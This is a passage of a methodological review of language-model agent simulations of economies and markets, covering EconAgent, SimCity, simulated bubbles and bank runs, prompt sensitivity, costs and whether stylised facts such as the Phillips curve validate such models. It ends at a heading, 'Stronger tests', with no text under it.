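Setting up an experiment in a simulator like this takes programming skill and many small decisions. *AgentEconomist* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives much of that work to an AI research assistant. The assistant runs experiments in AgentEconomy, a simulator by the same team with households, firms, a government, a bank, and markets for labour and goods. Language models make choices such as how much to work and what to charge. The households start from profiles in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American families since 1968.

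A researcher types in a hunch, and the assistant searches a library of more than 13,000 economics papers. It then proposes a hypothesis that the simulator can test, or explains why it can't find one. It sets up groups that differ in as few settings as possible, runs them and returns charts. The researcher can change the plan at any stage.

In the team's example, a researcher wanted to know whether government support for innovation raises household consumption. The assistant switched the support on for one group and left it off for another. With support, consumption was 4.3 percent higher, income 27.9 percent higher and wealth 21.7 percent higher, and inequality rose slightly. The directions are plausible, but the sizes are odd because consumption rose so little relative to income. If households would otherwise have spent nine-tenths of their income, they spent only about 14 cents of each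 extra dollar, far less than economists would expect from a lasting rise in income.

Chen and colleagues present the example as a demonstration that the process gives coherent results, and don't claim to have discovered anything about innovation. Coherent results are easy to get here because the assistant bases its hypotheses on economics papers, and the households run on models that were probably trained on many of the same papers. The households' behavior is therefore likely to match the hypotheses whether or not the theory is right.

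In the main evaluation, doctoral students working on economic modelling compared the assistant's hypotheses with those of a general chatbot, usually GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. On a five-point scale, they gave the assistant 4.50 for its use of literature and 4.05 for novelty, compared with 3.11 and 3.12 for the chatbot. The students knew which system was which, and only 14 submitted usable records. Simulation is the slow and compute-intensive part of the process. Five households and five rounds of experiments took about 20 minutes and 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Computation rises roughly in proportion to the number of households, so a population large enough to study inequality would need far more.

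### A pizza discount and a crowd

*EconSimulacra* (Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) studies a much smaller question, how online attention affects a shop. It simulates 30 language-model households hour by hour for nine days in December on a 10-by-10 grid. The households sleep, eat, travel, shop and post on a social network. A language model runs a grocery shop, while a pizza restaurant follows fixed rules and cuts its pizza price by 40 percent from 23 to 25 December.

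The team wanted to reproduce a pattern from real shopping streets: attention brings in customers, but the effect weakens as the place gets crowded. They fitted a curve to each day's sales and the number of posts about pizza:

sales = a × posts² + b × posts + c

A positive b means that more posts are associated with higher sales, and a negative a means that this effect weakens as the number of posts grows. In all ten runs with each of four language models, b was positive and a was negative. The value of a ranged from −0.085 with Qwen3.6 to −0.416 with Llama 3.1.

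The households also have stress levels for hunger, tiredness, money, sleep and crowding, which hand-written formulas calculate from their recent experiences. When the team removed the stress levels and gave the model the raw history instead, a was no longer negative with any of the four models. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that stress levels link the different parts of life. It also follows that the crowding effect depended on a formula that turned crowds into discomfort, rather than on the language models' own knowledge of how people behave.

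The simulation has no labour or financial market, so a household's spending has no effect on anyone's job. An earlier simulation by the same team, *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026), includes work, taxes and subsidies, but only the households use a language model, while the firm and government follow rules.

### Do simulated traders produce bubbles and herds?

*SimCity* has shares in firms but no stock exchange. Researchers have mostly studied trading in standalone markets, where traders do not hold jobs or buy groceries and a crash does not close any factories.

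*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) adapts an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith and colleagues ran with people in 1988. Twenty traders, all run by the same language model, each start with 100 units of cash and 4 shares and trade for 20 rounds. Each round, a share pays 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, which averages 0.7, and cash earns 5 percent interest. Since 14 in cash also earns 0.7 per round, a share is worth 14 throughout, and any price far above that is a bubble.

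Averaged over 14 language models, prices rose above the share's value of 14 in the early rounds and then fell back, much as they do in experiments with people. Like real investors, the traders expected recent price rises to continue and tended to sell shares that had gained value. But results varied widely between models. With DeepSeek V3, the mean squared error of the price was 0.001, so the price almost never left 14. With Llama 3.1 70B it was 113.8, a typical error of about 11, while the newer Llama 3.3 70B priced the share almost perfectly. GPT-4o mini, which plays the households and firms in *SimCity*, had a mean squared error of 106, close to the worst.

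Prompts also affected the bubbles, which grew when traders were encouraged to follow price trends and shrank when they were told to focus on the share's real value. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require commercial trading systems to include the instruction to focus on real value. The results also make it hard to treat the simulated bubbles as evidence about people, since a researcher can produce or avoid a bubble by choosing the model or the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that the models' training data includes accounts of Smith's experiment.

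Other simulations are designed to resemble a real exchange. The survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025) describes TwinMarket (2025), in which traders hold beliefs, read news and follow each other on a social network. With up to 1,000 traders, it reproduced two well-known features of real prices. Extreme movements were more common than a bell curve would predict, and turbulent days came in clusters. Optimism also spread from trader to trader until it pushed prices up.

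*Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with the real Chinese market over the first half of 2025, using 50 stocks. The correlation between simulated and real returns was 0.201 for TwinMarket, 0.250 for StockAgent, a similar simulator, and −0.089 for a market of rule-based traders. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in returns. The language models therefore helped a little with the direction of prices but not with the size of price swings, where the rule-based traders had an error of 0.90 percentage points, against 0.97 for TwinMarket and 0.95 for StockAgent.

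The same team tested whether traders follow their personas. They described the same trader in five ways, from bold to very cautious, and measured the size of its orders. In five of six cases, a more cautious description led to larger orders at some point on the scale. StockAgent's value investors, who look for underpriced shares, raised their orders from 0.26 to 2.10 percent of their wealth when the description changed from the second most cautious to the most cautious.

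Cao and colleagues responded by limiting the language model's role. In their own simulator, it reads the news once for each type of investor, and a formula with an explicit setting for caution turns its assessment into each trader's orders. This raised the correlation slightly, to 0.264, and cut the volatility error to 0.72. It also meant that the number of model calls needed to read the news no longer grew with the number of traders. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly has the model choose only whether to buy or sell, while rules set the price and quantity. When such traders were added, shares near their all-time high tended to earn less afterwards, as they do in real markets. Rule-based traders alone had not reproduced this pattern.

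The evidence on herding is mixed. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), Federal Reserve experiments found that language-model agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information, while another test found that models copy analysts' ratings when the prompt includes them. The contents of the prompt may explain the difference. Niu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models*, ran five markets based on TwinMarket, each with ten traders, and announced a reference price every day without telling the traders to follow it. The reference prices came from the real history of a Chinese share index in one set of runs, and from a mirror image that fell whenever the real index rose in another.

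The simulated prices followed both the real path and the invented one, with match scores of 0.92 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. With news added, the scores were 0.83 and 0.78. Niu and colleagues present this as a way to steer a simulated market. It is also a reason to be cautious about judging such a market by its resemblance to history, because traders who can see a number that tracks the real price may reproduce history without understanding anything about it.

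### Bank runs

Simulations of credit have so far focused more on panics than on ordinary lending. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) includes an experiment in which fifteen bank depositors decide in each of twelve rounds whether to withdraw their money. The bank is sound if they stay, but if many leave, it has to sell assets at a discount to pay them and can fail. In another, eight lenders decide whether to renew a company's loans as they fall due.

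Across seven language models, with five runs each, the bank failed in 77 percent of runs and the company in 83 percent. No agent was told to cause trouble. When depositors could form a coalition whose members promised to keep their money in, the bank's failure rate fell to 26 percent. For the company, an agreement organised by the borrower worked better than a coalition of lenders. Both approaches depended on getting enough commitments before people started to leave.

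The failure rates call for some caution. Each agent gives a probability of withdrawing, and the program makes a random draw to decide whether it does. If every depositor gave a 5 percent chance in each round, about 46 percent would leave within the twelve rounds, although all of them had been nearly certain to stay each time. The researchers also chose the bank's finances so that both survival and failure were possible. They compared the models with each other and with different sets of rules, but not with people, so the 77 percent doesn't show whether language models panic more easily than human depositors.

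*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) does compare its language-model depositors with people, using laboratory experiments. The depositors are part of a social network, and one version is modelled on Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic, two American banks that failed in 2023. Like the simulated stock markets, both bank-run projects simulate only the financial system. A real bank failure can leave firms unable to pay wages, and their workers then spend less. *SimCity* has the firms, wages and shops to simulate that, but its only bank is the central bank, and depositors have no reason to start a run on it.

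## How much do the results depend on the design?

China cut its income tax on wages in the autumn of 2018. *S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated the effect on 1,060 urban households, whose incomes rose by about 221 yuan (some $30) by the end of that year. The simulations used the same households and bookkeeping and differed only in what made the decisions. With a formula that picks the most satisfying lifetime spending plan, households spent 250 yuan more over four months. With a language model of 4 billion parameters they spent 503 yuan more, and with one of 9 billion they spent 904 yuan less. The larger model had come slightly closer than the formula to these households' real spending over the year, yet the two disagreed on whether the tax cut raised or lowered spending.

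### A language model or a formula?

In *From Heard to Lived Opinions*, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B makes the decisions for 20 households, while fixed rules run one firm and the government. Each household chooses whether to work and consume a low, medium or high amount, and writes its opinion of society. Because only the households can behave unexpectedly, the team can trace odd behaviour to the model or its prompt.

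The rules still shape what the households live through. After each household's turn, the firm changes its price by

0.2 × (consumption − output) / output

A household that chooses medium work and high consumption early in a run produces about 5.9 units and buys 7.5, so the price rises by about 5 percent before the next household decides. If the number in the price formula were 0.02, the same purchase would raise the price by half a percent. The team found that opinions shifted more when prices moved more, with a correlation of about 0.15. Much of the instability that the households reacted to therefore came from how the builders set the formula. Under the simulation's rules, anger about taxes also can't lead to a new policy because taxes never change, and opinions do not directly affect work or spending.

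### Which model?

Language models differ in how well they plan a budget. Hao and Xie (2025), in *A Multi-LLM-Agent-Based Framework for Economic and Public Policy Analysis*, used these differences to simulate education groups by giving each group a different model. They argue that a capable model keeps its abilities even when told to play someone with little schooling.

To rank five models, Hao and Xie had each one play a middle-aged city-dweller in China deciding how much to spend while working and how much in retirement. The prompt included a formula for satisfaction, so the problem had a right answer of about 726,000 units while working and 800,000 in retirement. Each model tried 16 times. Hao and Xie then matched the models to groups in a population of 100, using incomes from a Chinese household survey.

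| Model | Answers within 5% of the best | Education group | People out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.6% | Four-year college or more | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | Three-year college | 12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0% | Senior high school | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | Junior high school | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.6% | Primary school | 18 |

Next they taxed interest on savings at rates from 0 to 100 percent, this time without giving the models a formula. Saving generally fell as the tax rose. The two college groups reacted most, while the two least educated groups saved cautiously and changed little.

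The experiment can't show that education caused the difference, because each group had its own model and its own income. Running every model with every group's income, 25 combinations in all, would separate the effects of model and income. The ranking is also a poor stand-in for schooling. Llama's plans missed the budget by 31 percent on average, mostly because it left money unspent, and people who left school early do not usually make that error. Newer models would probably all solve the problem, so the ranking would class everyone as a college graduate.

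Hao and Xie call the matching "pragmatic". They found that a standard setting for households' preferences predicts a nearly flat saving rate of about 28 percent, and they had to change the setting substantially to match the models' responses. They suggest that standard settings may understate how people react to taxes. It is at least as likely that the models overreacted to the tax rate because it stood out as one of a few numbers in the prompt.

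### Who are the agents?

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested personas on four models, varying gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. Personas did not significantly change how consistently the models managed a budget, but in games about sharing money and taking risks, they changed the result in 36 percent of comparisons. Occupations had an effect in 48 percent and other traits in 26 percent.

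The team recommends leaving personas out unless the research needs them, and a simulated economy does need them. Another problem is that much of a model's training text about a group comes from outsiders, so a model playing an elderly farmer may produce other people's idea of one.

The results also depend on how the personas are drawn. Liu and colleagues' *EconAI*, like EconAgent, draws ages separately from wages and jobs, so it can easily produce an 18-year-old surgeon. Li and colleagues in Hong Kong instead drew each household's finances together, conditional on its age, income and spending. A badly drawn persona may be worse than none. In their test, the model correctly predicted 71.2 percent of people's survey answers with no persona, 74.4 percent with the person's own and 69.6 percent with somebody else's.

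### How much do they remember?

*EconAI* stores summaries of past events in one memory and the current context in another. Removing the history destabilised unemployment, but memory is not the only thing that steadies this economy. Liu and colleagues also average each household's confidence index over time:

new index = λ × old index + (1 − λ) × the model's latest score

Liu and colleagues set λ between 0.8 and 0.95. The effect of a bad spell halves after about three updates at 0.8 and about 14 at 0.95. Averaging of this kind smooths its inputs, so it is unsurprising that unemployment also became more volatile without the index. The team accepts that λ needs more testing.

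When they removed the effect of investment, unemployment varied less, which if anything suggests that investment destabilises the economy. They instead took it as a sign that investment stabilises the economy.

### The wording of the question

Rewording a prompt can change the results a lot or hardly at all, depending on the model. In *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), language models simulated 224 people who inject drugs, each under two housing conditions. The researchers then paraphrased the prompt and checked whether housing still changed each person's overdose risk in the same direction. The direction stayed the same for everyone with DeepSeek v3.2, for 49 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and for 32 percent with GPT-OSS-120B. This measure is strict because it counts even a change from no effect to a tiny one as a disagreement.

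By contrast, *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) reports that rewording changed the average error of a simulated confidence index by at most 0.006 points. The choice of model mattered more, with the correlation between simulated and real monthly changes ranging from 0.57 to 0.70 across four model families.

One study measured an index, which averages over many households, so individual changes can cancel out. The housing test measured how each person responded to a change. Someone simulating a tax reform needs to know how people respond, and those responses seem more fragile than the index.

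The opinion study's prompt includes the sentence "those who are financially struggling should work hard", which could explain why poor households worked more. To test this, the team deleted the sentence, and the measured tendency of poor households to work more shrank by only about 6 percent.

The language a prompt is written in can affect the results more than any sentence in it. Li and colleagues asked one model, in English and in Chinese, whether households would borrow for a large purchase. Raising the size of the purchase and the credit limit by half increased simulated spending by 17,148 yuan per household with the English prompt and by 1,194 yuan with the Chinese prompt.

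### A number or a menu?

Wang and colleagues had models divide 100 points between two accounts, either by naming any number or by choosing from a menu of 21 options. They scored the consistency of the choices from 0 to 1, where 0.85 means roughly that contradictory choices wasted 15 percent of the money. When the choices involved risk, the menu lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.95 to 0.85 and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.98 to 0.90. The scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were unaffected. In the games about sharing and risk, however, the menu changed the result in 55 percent of comparisons across the four models.

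Putting 25 decisions into one prompt, which saves tokens, reduced Qwen's score from 0.98 to 0.74. The scores of the two larger models again barely changed. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the sensitive models, also plays the households in the opinion study and every role in the LLM Economist.

Menus also limit the results in a more mechanical way. In the opinion study, "low" consumption means 5 to 6 units and "high" means 7 to 8, so in any turn the richest household can consume at most 60 percent more than the poorest. In the test of the Chinese tax cut, households chose among 33 shares of their cash, spaced about 3 percentage points apart. For a household with 32,000 yuan, one step is 1,000 yuan, more than four times the tax cut. Such a household either ignores the extra income or changes its choice by far more than it received, which probably helps explain the odd responses of the two language models.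 The formula's answer also dropped, from 293 yuan to 250, when it had to use the menu.

### Chance, repetition and turns

Temperature controls how much randomness a model's answers contain. Wang and colleagues found that temperatures between 0 and 1 made no difference to the consistency of budget choices. They recommend using the provider's default temperature and a fixed seed, a number meant to make random draws repeatable. A seed doesn't always work. According to *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of simulated traders, OpenAI describes seeded answers as "(mostly) deterministic", and Google's interface does not allow runs to be reproduced with a seed.

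Researchers therefore need repeated runs, and the number depends on the size of the effect they are looking for. Suppose unemployment varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and a tax cut lowers it by 1 point. By the usual rule of thumb, researchers need about 16 × (2/1)², or 64, runs of each policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Adding households to a run does not replace extra runs, because all the households in a run share the same prices and history. The opinion study used 30 runs, and EconAgent used five.

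The order in which agents act can also affect the results. Households in the opinion study act in a fixed sequence, and each one reads the opinions from the two turns before its own. Household 7 therefore always reads the opinions of households 5 and 6 and pays a price that they have just changed. In *SimCity*, agents see only information from earlier months, so no agent gains or loses by moving first. Shuffling the sequence at every step would be an easy way to test whether the order matters.

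### What does a large population cost?

The cost of a run is roughly

agents × months × tokens per decision × price per token

If each decision uses 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $1, a run the size of EconAgent's, with 100 households over 240 months, needs 24,000 decisions and 24 million tokens. It would cost $24, close to the $30 EconAgent reported. A run with a million households would cost $240,000. Comparing two policies with 64 runs each would cost about $3,000 with 100 households and $31 million with a million.

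A small population is enough for some questions. Inflation looked much the same when Liu and colleagues raised the number of households from 100 to 300. In *Modeling U.S. Attitudes Toward China via an Event-Steered Multi-Agent Simulator* (2026), accuracy improved up to 100 agents and then fell. But 100 households include, on average, one from the richest 1 percent, so a study of top tax rates would depend on a single persona.

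### Ways to simulate millions

One solution is to call the model less often. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a social-media simulator called OASIS that handles up to a million agents. Only some agents are active at any time, and some of their actions don't involve the model. Calling the model less often also reduces the flexible behaviour that was the reason for using it.

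In *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024) simulated all 8.4 million residents of New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic. They grouped residents into "archetypes" by traits such as age, gender and income, so that similar people could share answers. For each archetype, the program asked GPT-3.5 several times whether such a person would go to work. If two out of three answers were yes, each member had a 67 percent chance of working, drawn separately. One decision for the whole city took about 400 calls to the model.

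The team then compared how well three designs forecast unemployment. Two of them were allowed 300 language-model calls per step. The one that used its calls on archetypes for the full city had a mean squared error of 24.6. The other simulated only 300 people, each with their own call, and had an error of 57.0, worse than the third design, hand-written rules for the full city, at 41.1. This supports simulating the whole population, at least in an epidemic, where 300 people are too few to reproduce how a disease spreads. The number of people simulated may matter less for household budgets.

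When agents of the same archetype share answers, the simulation ignores differences in their personal histories. A worker who has run out of savings gets the same chance of working as a similar worker with plenty, unless savings are part of the archetype. Adding ten levels of savings and ten of last month's spending to the archetypes would multiply the number of model calls by 100.

When everyone in an archetype shares one estimated probability, they also share its error. If 200,000 people each have a 67 percent chance of taking an action, individual luck changes the share who take it by about a tenth of a percentage point. But an estimate of that chance from three model replies can easily be 27 points off, so the result can look precise and still be wrong. Chopra and colleagues found that asking GPT-3.5 more times per archetype improved its results significantly.

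Small specialised models are another way to cut the cost. Li and colleagues in Hong Kong trained one with 421 million parameters on 2.9 million examples drawn from surveys. It reads a prompt, about 160 tokens long in the team's tests, and scores the options on a menu instead of writing text. They used it to simulate 12 million households in just under four hours on 14 graphics processors.

Each household first chose whether to postpone a 20,000-yuan purchase, borrow half the price or borrow all of it. It then made the same choice with a purchase and credit limit of 30,000 yuan. After each decision, an accounting program calculated the household's cash, repayments and debt for the next 12 months. The 24 months of accounts therefore come from two decisions per household, whereas EconAgent's households would have made 24. With so few decisions, and with no household's purchase affecting another's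 job or prices, the study is closer to a large survey with calculated accounts than to a simulated economy.

The larger limit raised average spending by 2,887 yuan over the year and the share of households that defaulted by 1.7 percentage points. But all 2.36 million households headed by someone aged 65 or over put off the purchase both times. This may be partly because the program always picks the highest-scoring option. If the model gave "put it off" a 60 percent chance for one type of household, all of those households would put it off, whereas about 40 percent would buy if the choice were drawn at random, as in the New York simulation. The team says the pattern needs checking against what older people actually buy.

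A small model of this kind can't give reasons or suggest an option it wasn't offered. It also did only 2.8 percentage points better than always guessing the most common survey answer.

### What should a study report?

Gaps in published papers can stop others from checking a result. The opinion study's table of settings lists a base tax rate of 0.010, or 1 percent, but its sample prompts give 10 percent, and the tax paid in one example fits the higher rate. Anyone who rebuilt the economy from the table would tax it at a tenth of the intended rate.

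*EconAI* uses a function called σ to convert the model's answers into final decisions but does not define it. If σ is the logistic function, as the symbol often means, a household that answers 0.96 for work and has neutral confidence has a 72 percent chance of working. If σ only limits values to between 0 and 1, the chance is 96 percent.

Llama scored 3.57 percent in the education study, which equals 1 in 28. Two figures from each of the 16 trials would make 32, so two trials may have produced no usable answer. Only four of the 12 published experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed gave the share of invalid answers.

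At a minimum, a study should report:

- the exact model version, the dates of the runs, the temperature and the seeds
- the full prompts in their original language, with every formula that turns answers into actions and the values used in the code
- how the team drew the personas, and which traits it drew together
- the order in which agents act and what each can see
- the number of independent runs per policy, and the spread between them as well as the average
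- the share of invalid answers and what the program did with them
- the main result with a second model, with a reworded prompt, and with a simple formula making the households' decisions

Teams should also publish their code and the models' raw replies. Companies retire old models, but others could still rerun the accounting from saved replies. The University of Hong Kong team has released its models but not the engine that ran the 12 million households.

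According to *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026), checking how prompt wording affects the results can become prohibitively expensive compared with checks on older agent-based models. It is affordable with 100 households. Testing two policies, two models and two wordings, with 30 runs of each combination, takes 240 runs and costs about $5,800 at the prices assumed above.

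## Do familiar economic patterns show that a simulation is right?

Most teams that build a simulated economy defend it by showing that it reproduces stylised facts, the patterns economists regularly find in real economies. They reason that nobody told the agents to make inflation fall when unemployment rises. If it does fall, the agents' separate decisions must have produced the pattern, so those decisions probably resemble real people's. Li and colleagues defended EconAgent this way. Over 20 simulated years, they found a correlation of −0.619 between unemployment and wage inflation (the Phillips curve) and −0.918 between the growth of unemployment and the growth of output (Okun's law), where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

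### SimCity's checklist

The *SimCity* team collected seven regularities from the economics literature. Besides the Phillips curve, Okun's law and price stickiness, the checklist includes:

- the Beveridge curve: firms have fewer unfilled jobs when unemployment is high
- price elasticity of demand: people buy less of a good when its price rises, and how much less depends on the good
- Engel's law: richer households spend more on food, but a smaller share of their income
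- investment volatility: investment swings more than output, and consumption swings less

The team tested a city of 200 households, mostly using the 12 years when the population was fixed, and reports finding all seven patterns. A 10 percent price rise cut purchases of food and drink by less than 10 percent and purchases of vehicles by more, as in real data. The plots of the Phillips curve and Okun's law each have 48 points, one per quarter. With 48 points, a correlation of about −0.29 is statistically significant, so a weak relationship can pass. The researchers also note that recent studies of real economies find a shallow Phillips curve, so a steeper one isn't better.

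The patterns appeared in three runs with different random seeds, and the main relationships held when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o mini, so they are unlikely to be due to chance or a quirk of one model. But a pattern that comes from the city's formulas would also persist if the seed or model changed.

The team then compared five simulators:

| Pattern | AI Economist | EconAgent | Lengnick | CATS | SimCity |
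|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips curve | – | yes | no | no | yes |
| Okun's law | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Beveridge curve | – | – | no | – | yes |
| Price elasticity | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Engel's law | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Investment volatility | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Price stickiness | – | – | – | – | yes |

A dash in the table means the simulator lacks the mechanism. Dashes fill 21 of the 28 cells for the older simulators, so the table mostly shows which ones have firms and several kinds of goods. Some dashes are debatable, since Lengnick's firms do set their own prices. Only three cells record a failure, and one is disputed. Lengnick reported a Beveridge curve, but the *SimCity* team couldn't reproduce it from a public version of the code. A second table compares features such as markets, taxes and maps. It lists only the two language-model simulators as interpretable,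 even though anyone can read Lengnick's rules line by line.

### Patterns that the rules supply

Okun's law can't fail in EconAgent, because every hour of work makes one unit of goods and Li and colleagues measure real output as units produced times a fixed price. It follows that

growth in real output = −(change in unemployment) / (1 − previous unemployment)

If a simulation's formula makes output proportional to employment, a rise in unemployment from 5 to 8 percent cuts output by 0.03 / 0.95, or 3.2 percent, whatever the simulated households think. That is too small a fall, since in American data output falls by roughly 6 percent when unemployment rises by three points, partly because firms also cut hours in a recession.

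Itkin (2026) confirmed this in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* by rebuilding EconAgent's market with a control group of households that each had a 50 percent chance of working, whatever their circumstances. Their Okun correlation was −0.998, closer to −1 than the language model's published figure. That published figure may be weaker because of how Li and colleagues measured unemployment. If they used its percentage growth, rises from 2 to 4 percent and from 6 to 12 percent both count as 100 percent growth, but output falls by 2 percent in the first case and 6.4 percent in the second.

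Several of the patterns in *SimCity* also come from its rules. *SimCity* treats Engel's law, the tendency of households to spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, as a sign that its agents have human-like preferences. But a formula makes every household buy a minimum of essential goods. Suppose the minimum costs 600 a month and every household spends another 5 percent of its income on food. A household with an income of 2,000 then spends 700, or 35 percent, and one with 6,000 spends 900, or 15 percent. The share falls as income rises, even though the two households have identical tastes.

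The same minimum makes demand for food respond weakly to price. The result for vehicles is better evidence. If the share of the budget spent on vehicles were fixed, a 10 percent price rise would cut purchases by about 9 percent, so a fall of more than 10 percent means that the language model also cut that share.

Volatile investment is hard to avoid in a city this small. In the team's sample template, a restaurant costs 500,000 to build and a sample household spends about 1,000 a month on goods, so one restaurant costs more than 200 such households would spend in two months.

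The Beveridge curve, in which vacancies fall as unemployment rises, is less likely to arise from a simulation's accounting alone. Suppose a simulated city has 210 jobs and 200 households, 190 of them employed. There are then 20 vacancies and 10 unemployed households. If five workers resign, both numbers rise by five instead of moving in opposite directions. The curve appears only if firms open positions in good times and close them in bad ones, so it depends on what the language model decides for firms.

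Financial simulations have the same problem. Itkin fitted simple formulas to trading decisions by DeepSeek and GPT-4o to try to reproduce the extreme price movements of the TwinMarket simulation. The formula traders followed trends and copied each other, but extreme movements were no more common than a bell curve predicts. They became common when Itkin changed the market's rules so that each trade moved the price further.

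### Where does EconAgent's Phillips curve come from?

The Phillips curve is a better test because EconAgent's price and wage rules tend to work against it. In the earlier example, 95 households work in a month when 16,000 units are in stock and households want 12,000. This imbalance of −0.25 lowers wages by up to 1.25 percent.

Now suppose three more households stay at home. Each would have made 168 units, so the stock drops by 504, to 15,496. Each also loses $4,200 in wages. If households spend 40 percent of their money and goods cost $30, demand drops by 3 × 4,200 × 0.40 / 30, or 168 units, to 11,832. The imbalance is now −0.236, and wages fall by up to 1.18 percent. Unemployment has risen and wage inflation has risen slightly with it, whereas under the Phillips curve it would fall.

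This is because an hour of lost work reduces supply by one unit but, in this example, demand by only a third of a unit. The sign reverses only when the stock is more than three times demand.

The households' choices therefore have to produce the curve, but they don't have to change much. If households spent 39.3 percent of their money instead of 40, demand would fall far enough to cancel the effect, and any larger cut would give the curve its usual slope. EconAgent's households choose what share to spend in steps of 0.02, so it is enough for a little over a third of them to choose 0.38 instead of 0.40. Li and colleagues attribute the curve to this kind of caution, because their households spent a smaller share of their money when unemployment was high.

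Itkin's results point to a different cause. Itkin tried three links between the economy and household behaviour and looked for the strongest Phillips curve each could produce. With a link through spending, the correlation reached only about −0.43, well short of the published −0.619. A link from employment to willingness to work gave a positive correlation. The simulation could match the published figure only when households became more willing to work as prices rose, which gave a correlation as strong as −0.80.

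If Itkin is right, EconAgent reverses the usual cause and effect between unemployment and inflation. In the usual account, low unemployment forces employers to compete for workers by raising pay, which raises prices. EconAgent has no employers, and its unemployment falls because rising prices draw people into work. If a government persuaded more people to work in this economy, the stock of goods would grow and inflation would probably fall, whereas the usual account predicts that it would rise. A planner who relied on EconAgent's curve would therefore get the wrong answer about this policy, even though the curve looks right.

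The strength of the curve also depends on choices that have nothing to do with households. Itkin collected thousands of decisions from DeepSeek using EconAgent's household prompts, fitted a 12-parameter formula to them, and ran 100 copies of the formula in the rebuilt market. When DeepSeek answered without reasoning first, the correlation was −0.43 with a plain description of inflation in the prompt and +0.04 with a more dramatic one. With step-by-step reasoning, the figures were −0.73 and −0.66. Related models gave −0.78 and −0.84. In a separate test with households that followed a formula, the correlation strengthened from −0.29 to −0.86 as the population grew from 20 to 500, because averaging over more households reduces noise.

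These figures come from a rebuilt market, and most come from a different language model than the GPT-3.5 used in the original, so they don't correct Li and colleagues' result. But they suggest that −0.619 depends partly on the model, the prompt and the choice of 100 households.

### Agents that have read the textbook

Agents in a simulated economy might reproduce the Phillips curve because their language model has read many explanations of it. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised a similar objection to an experiment on social conventions. Pairs of agents earned a reward for choosing the same word and a penalty for choosing different ones, and the whole group eventually settled on one word. The experimenters saw this as a convention emerging without central control. Barrie and Törnberg argue that the model may have recognised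 a well-known game and reproduced its known outcome.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the experimenters accept that contamination can spoil some experiments but deny that it rules out real group dynamics. They also point to a bias that arose only in the group and a critical mass beyond which a minority changes the convention. These results are harder to explain as recall than the basic convergence, although published experiments with people had already found a critical mass.

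The objection applies to some simulated economies more than others. EconAgent's household prompt doesn't include the unemployment rate, so a household would struggle to act out the Phillips curve directly, but it could still behave the way textbooks say households do. The prompt describes a lower wage as "due to the deflation of the labor market", whereas a real worker would just see a smaller pay offer. *SimCity*'s agents do see the city's unemployment rate, along with prices and interest rates, so the model has most of what it needs to recognise the situation.

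Language-model agents that act out textbook economics may still be realistic, since the textbook may describe people correctly. But their simulation adds no evidence for the theory, because the agents learned the theory from their training data.

### The same curve from different economies

Conventional agent-based models produce these curves too. *SimCity*'s table shows Okun's law in both rule-based models. *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* (2025) describes another model without language-model agents. In one randomly chosen run of that model, the Okun relation accounted for 49 percent of the variation and the link between unemployment and wage inflation for 18 percent, compared with 84 and 38 percent for EconAgent.

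Stronger curves are not necessarily more realistic. In the zero-growth model, the link between unemployment and price inflation accounted for only 0.3 percent of the variation, but the model's builders note that the link is also weak in recent real data. Simulated people may also be too alike, and households that all react in the same way would tend to produce unusually clean curves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies that measured the variety of simulated people's behaviour found that it varied less than real people's.

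*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) argues that a simulation can offer a sufficient explanation of a pattern but not a necessary one, because several mechanisms can produce it. More data can narrow the choice of mechanism. In Itkin's tests, a link through work and a link through spending could produce the same moderate Phillips curve, but one further fact, such as whether households spend a larger or smaller share when unemployment is high, was enough to distinguish them.

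Li and colleagues can reasonably reply that when they put rule-based households in the same market, the Phillips curve sloped the wrong way. This shows that EconAgent's market doesn't produce the curve by itself, which agrees with the arithmetic above. It is much weaker evidence that the language model behaves like people, because the failure may come from those particular rules. The rule-based households' willingness to work depended on the wage divided by savings, raised to the power 0.1. A 5 percent pay rise therefore made a household only about 0.5 percent more willing to work, too little to overcome the market's push in the other direction. Li and colleagues tried powers up to 0.5 before settling on 0.1.

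Rules with a stronger response to prices do pass the test. Itkin wrote a rule by hand in which willingness to work rose with prices, fitted the 12-number formula to the rule's decisions and got a correlation of −0.57, close to the published one. Without the link between prices and willingness to work, the curve almost disappeared. So the test detects whether households work more when prices rise, and a formula can produce that behavior as well as a language model can.

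### Stronger tests

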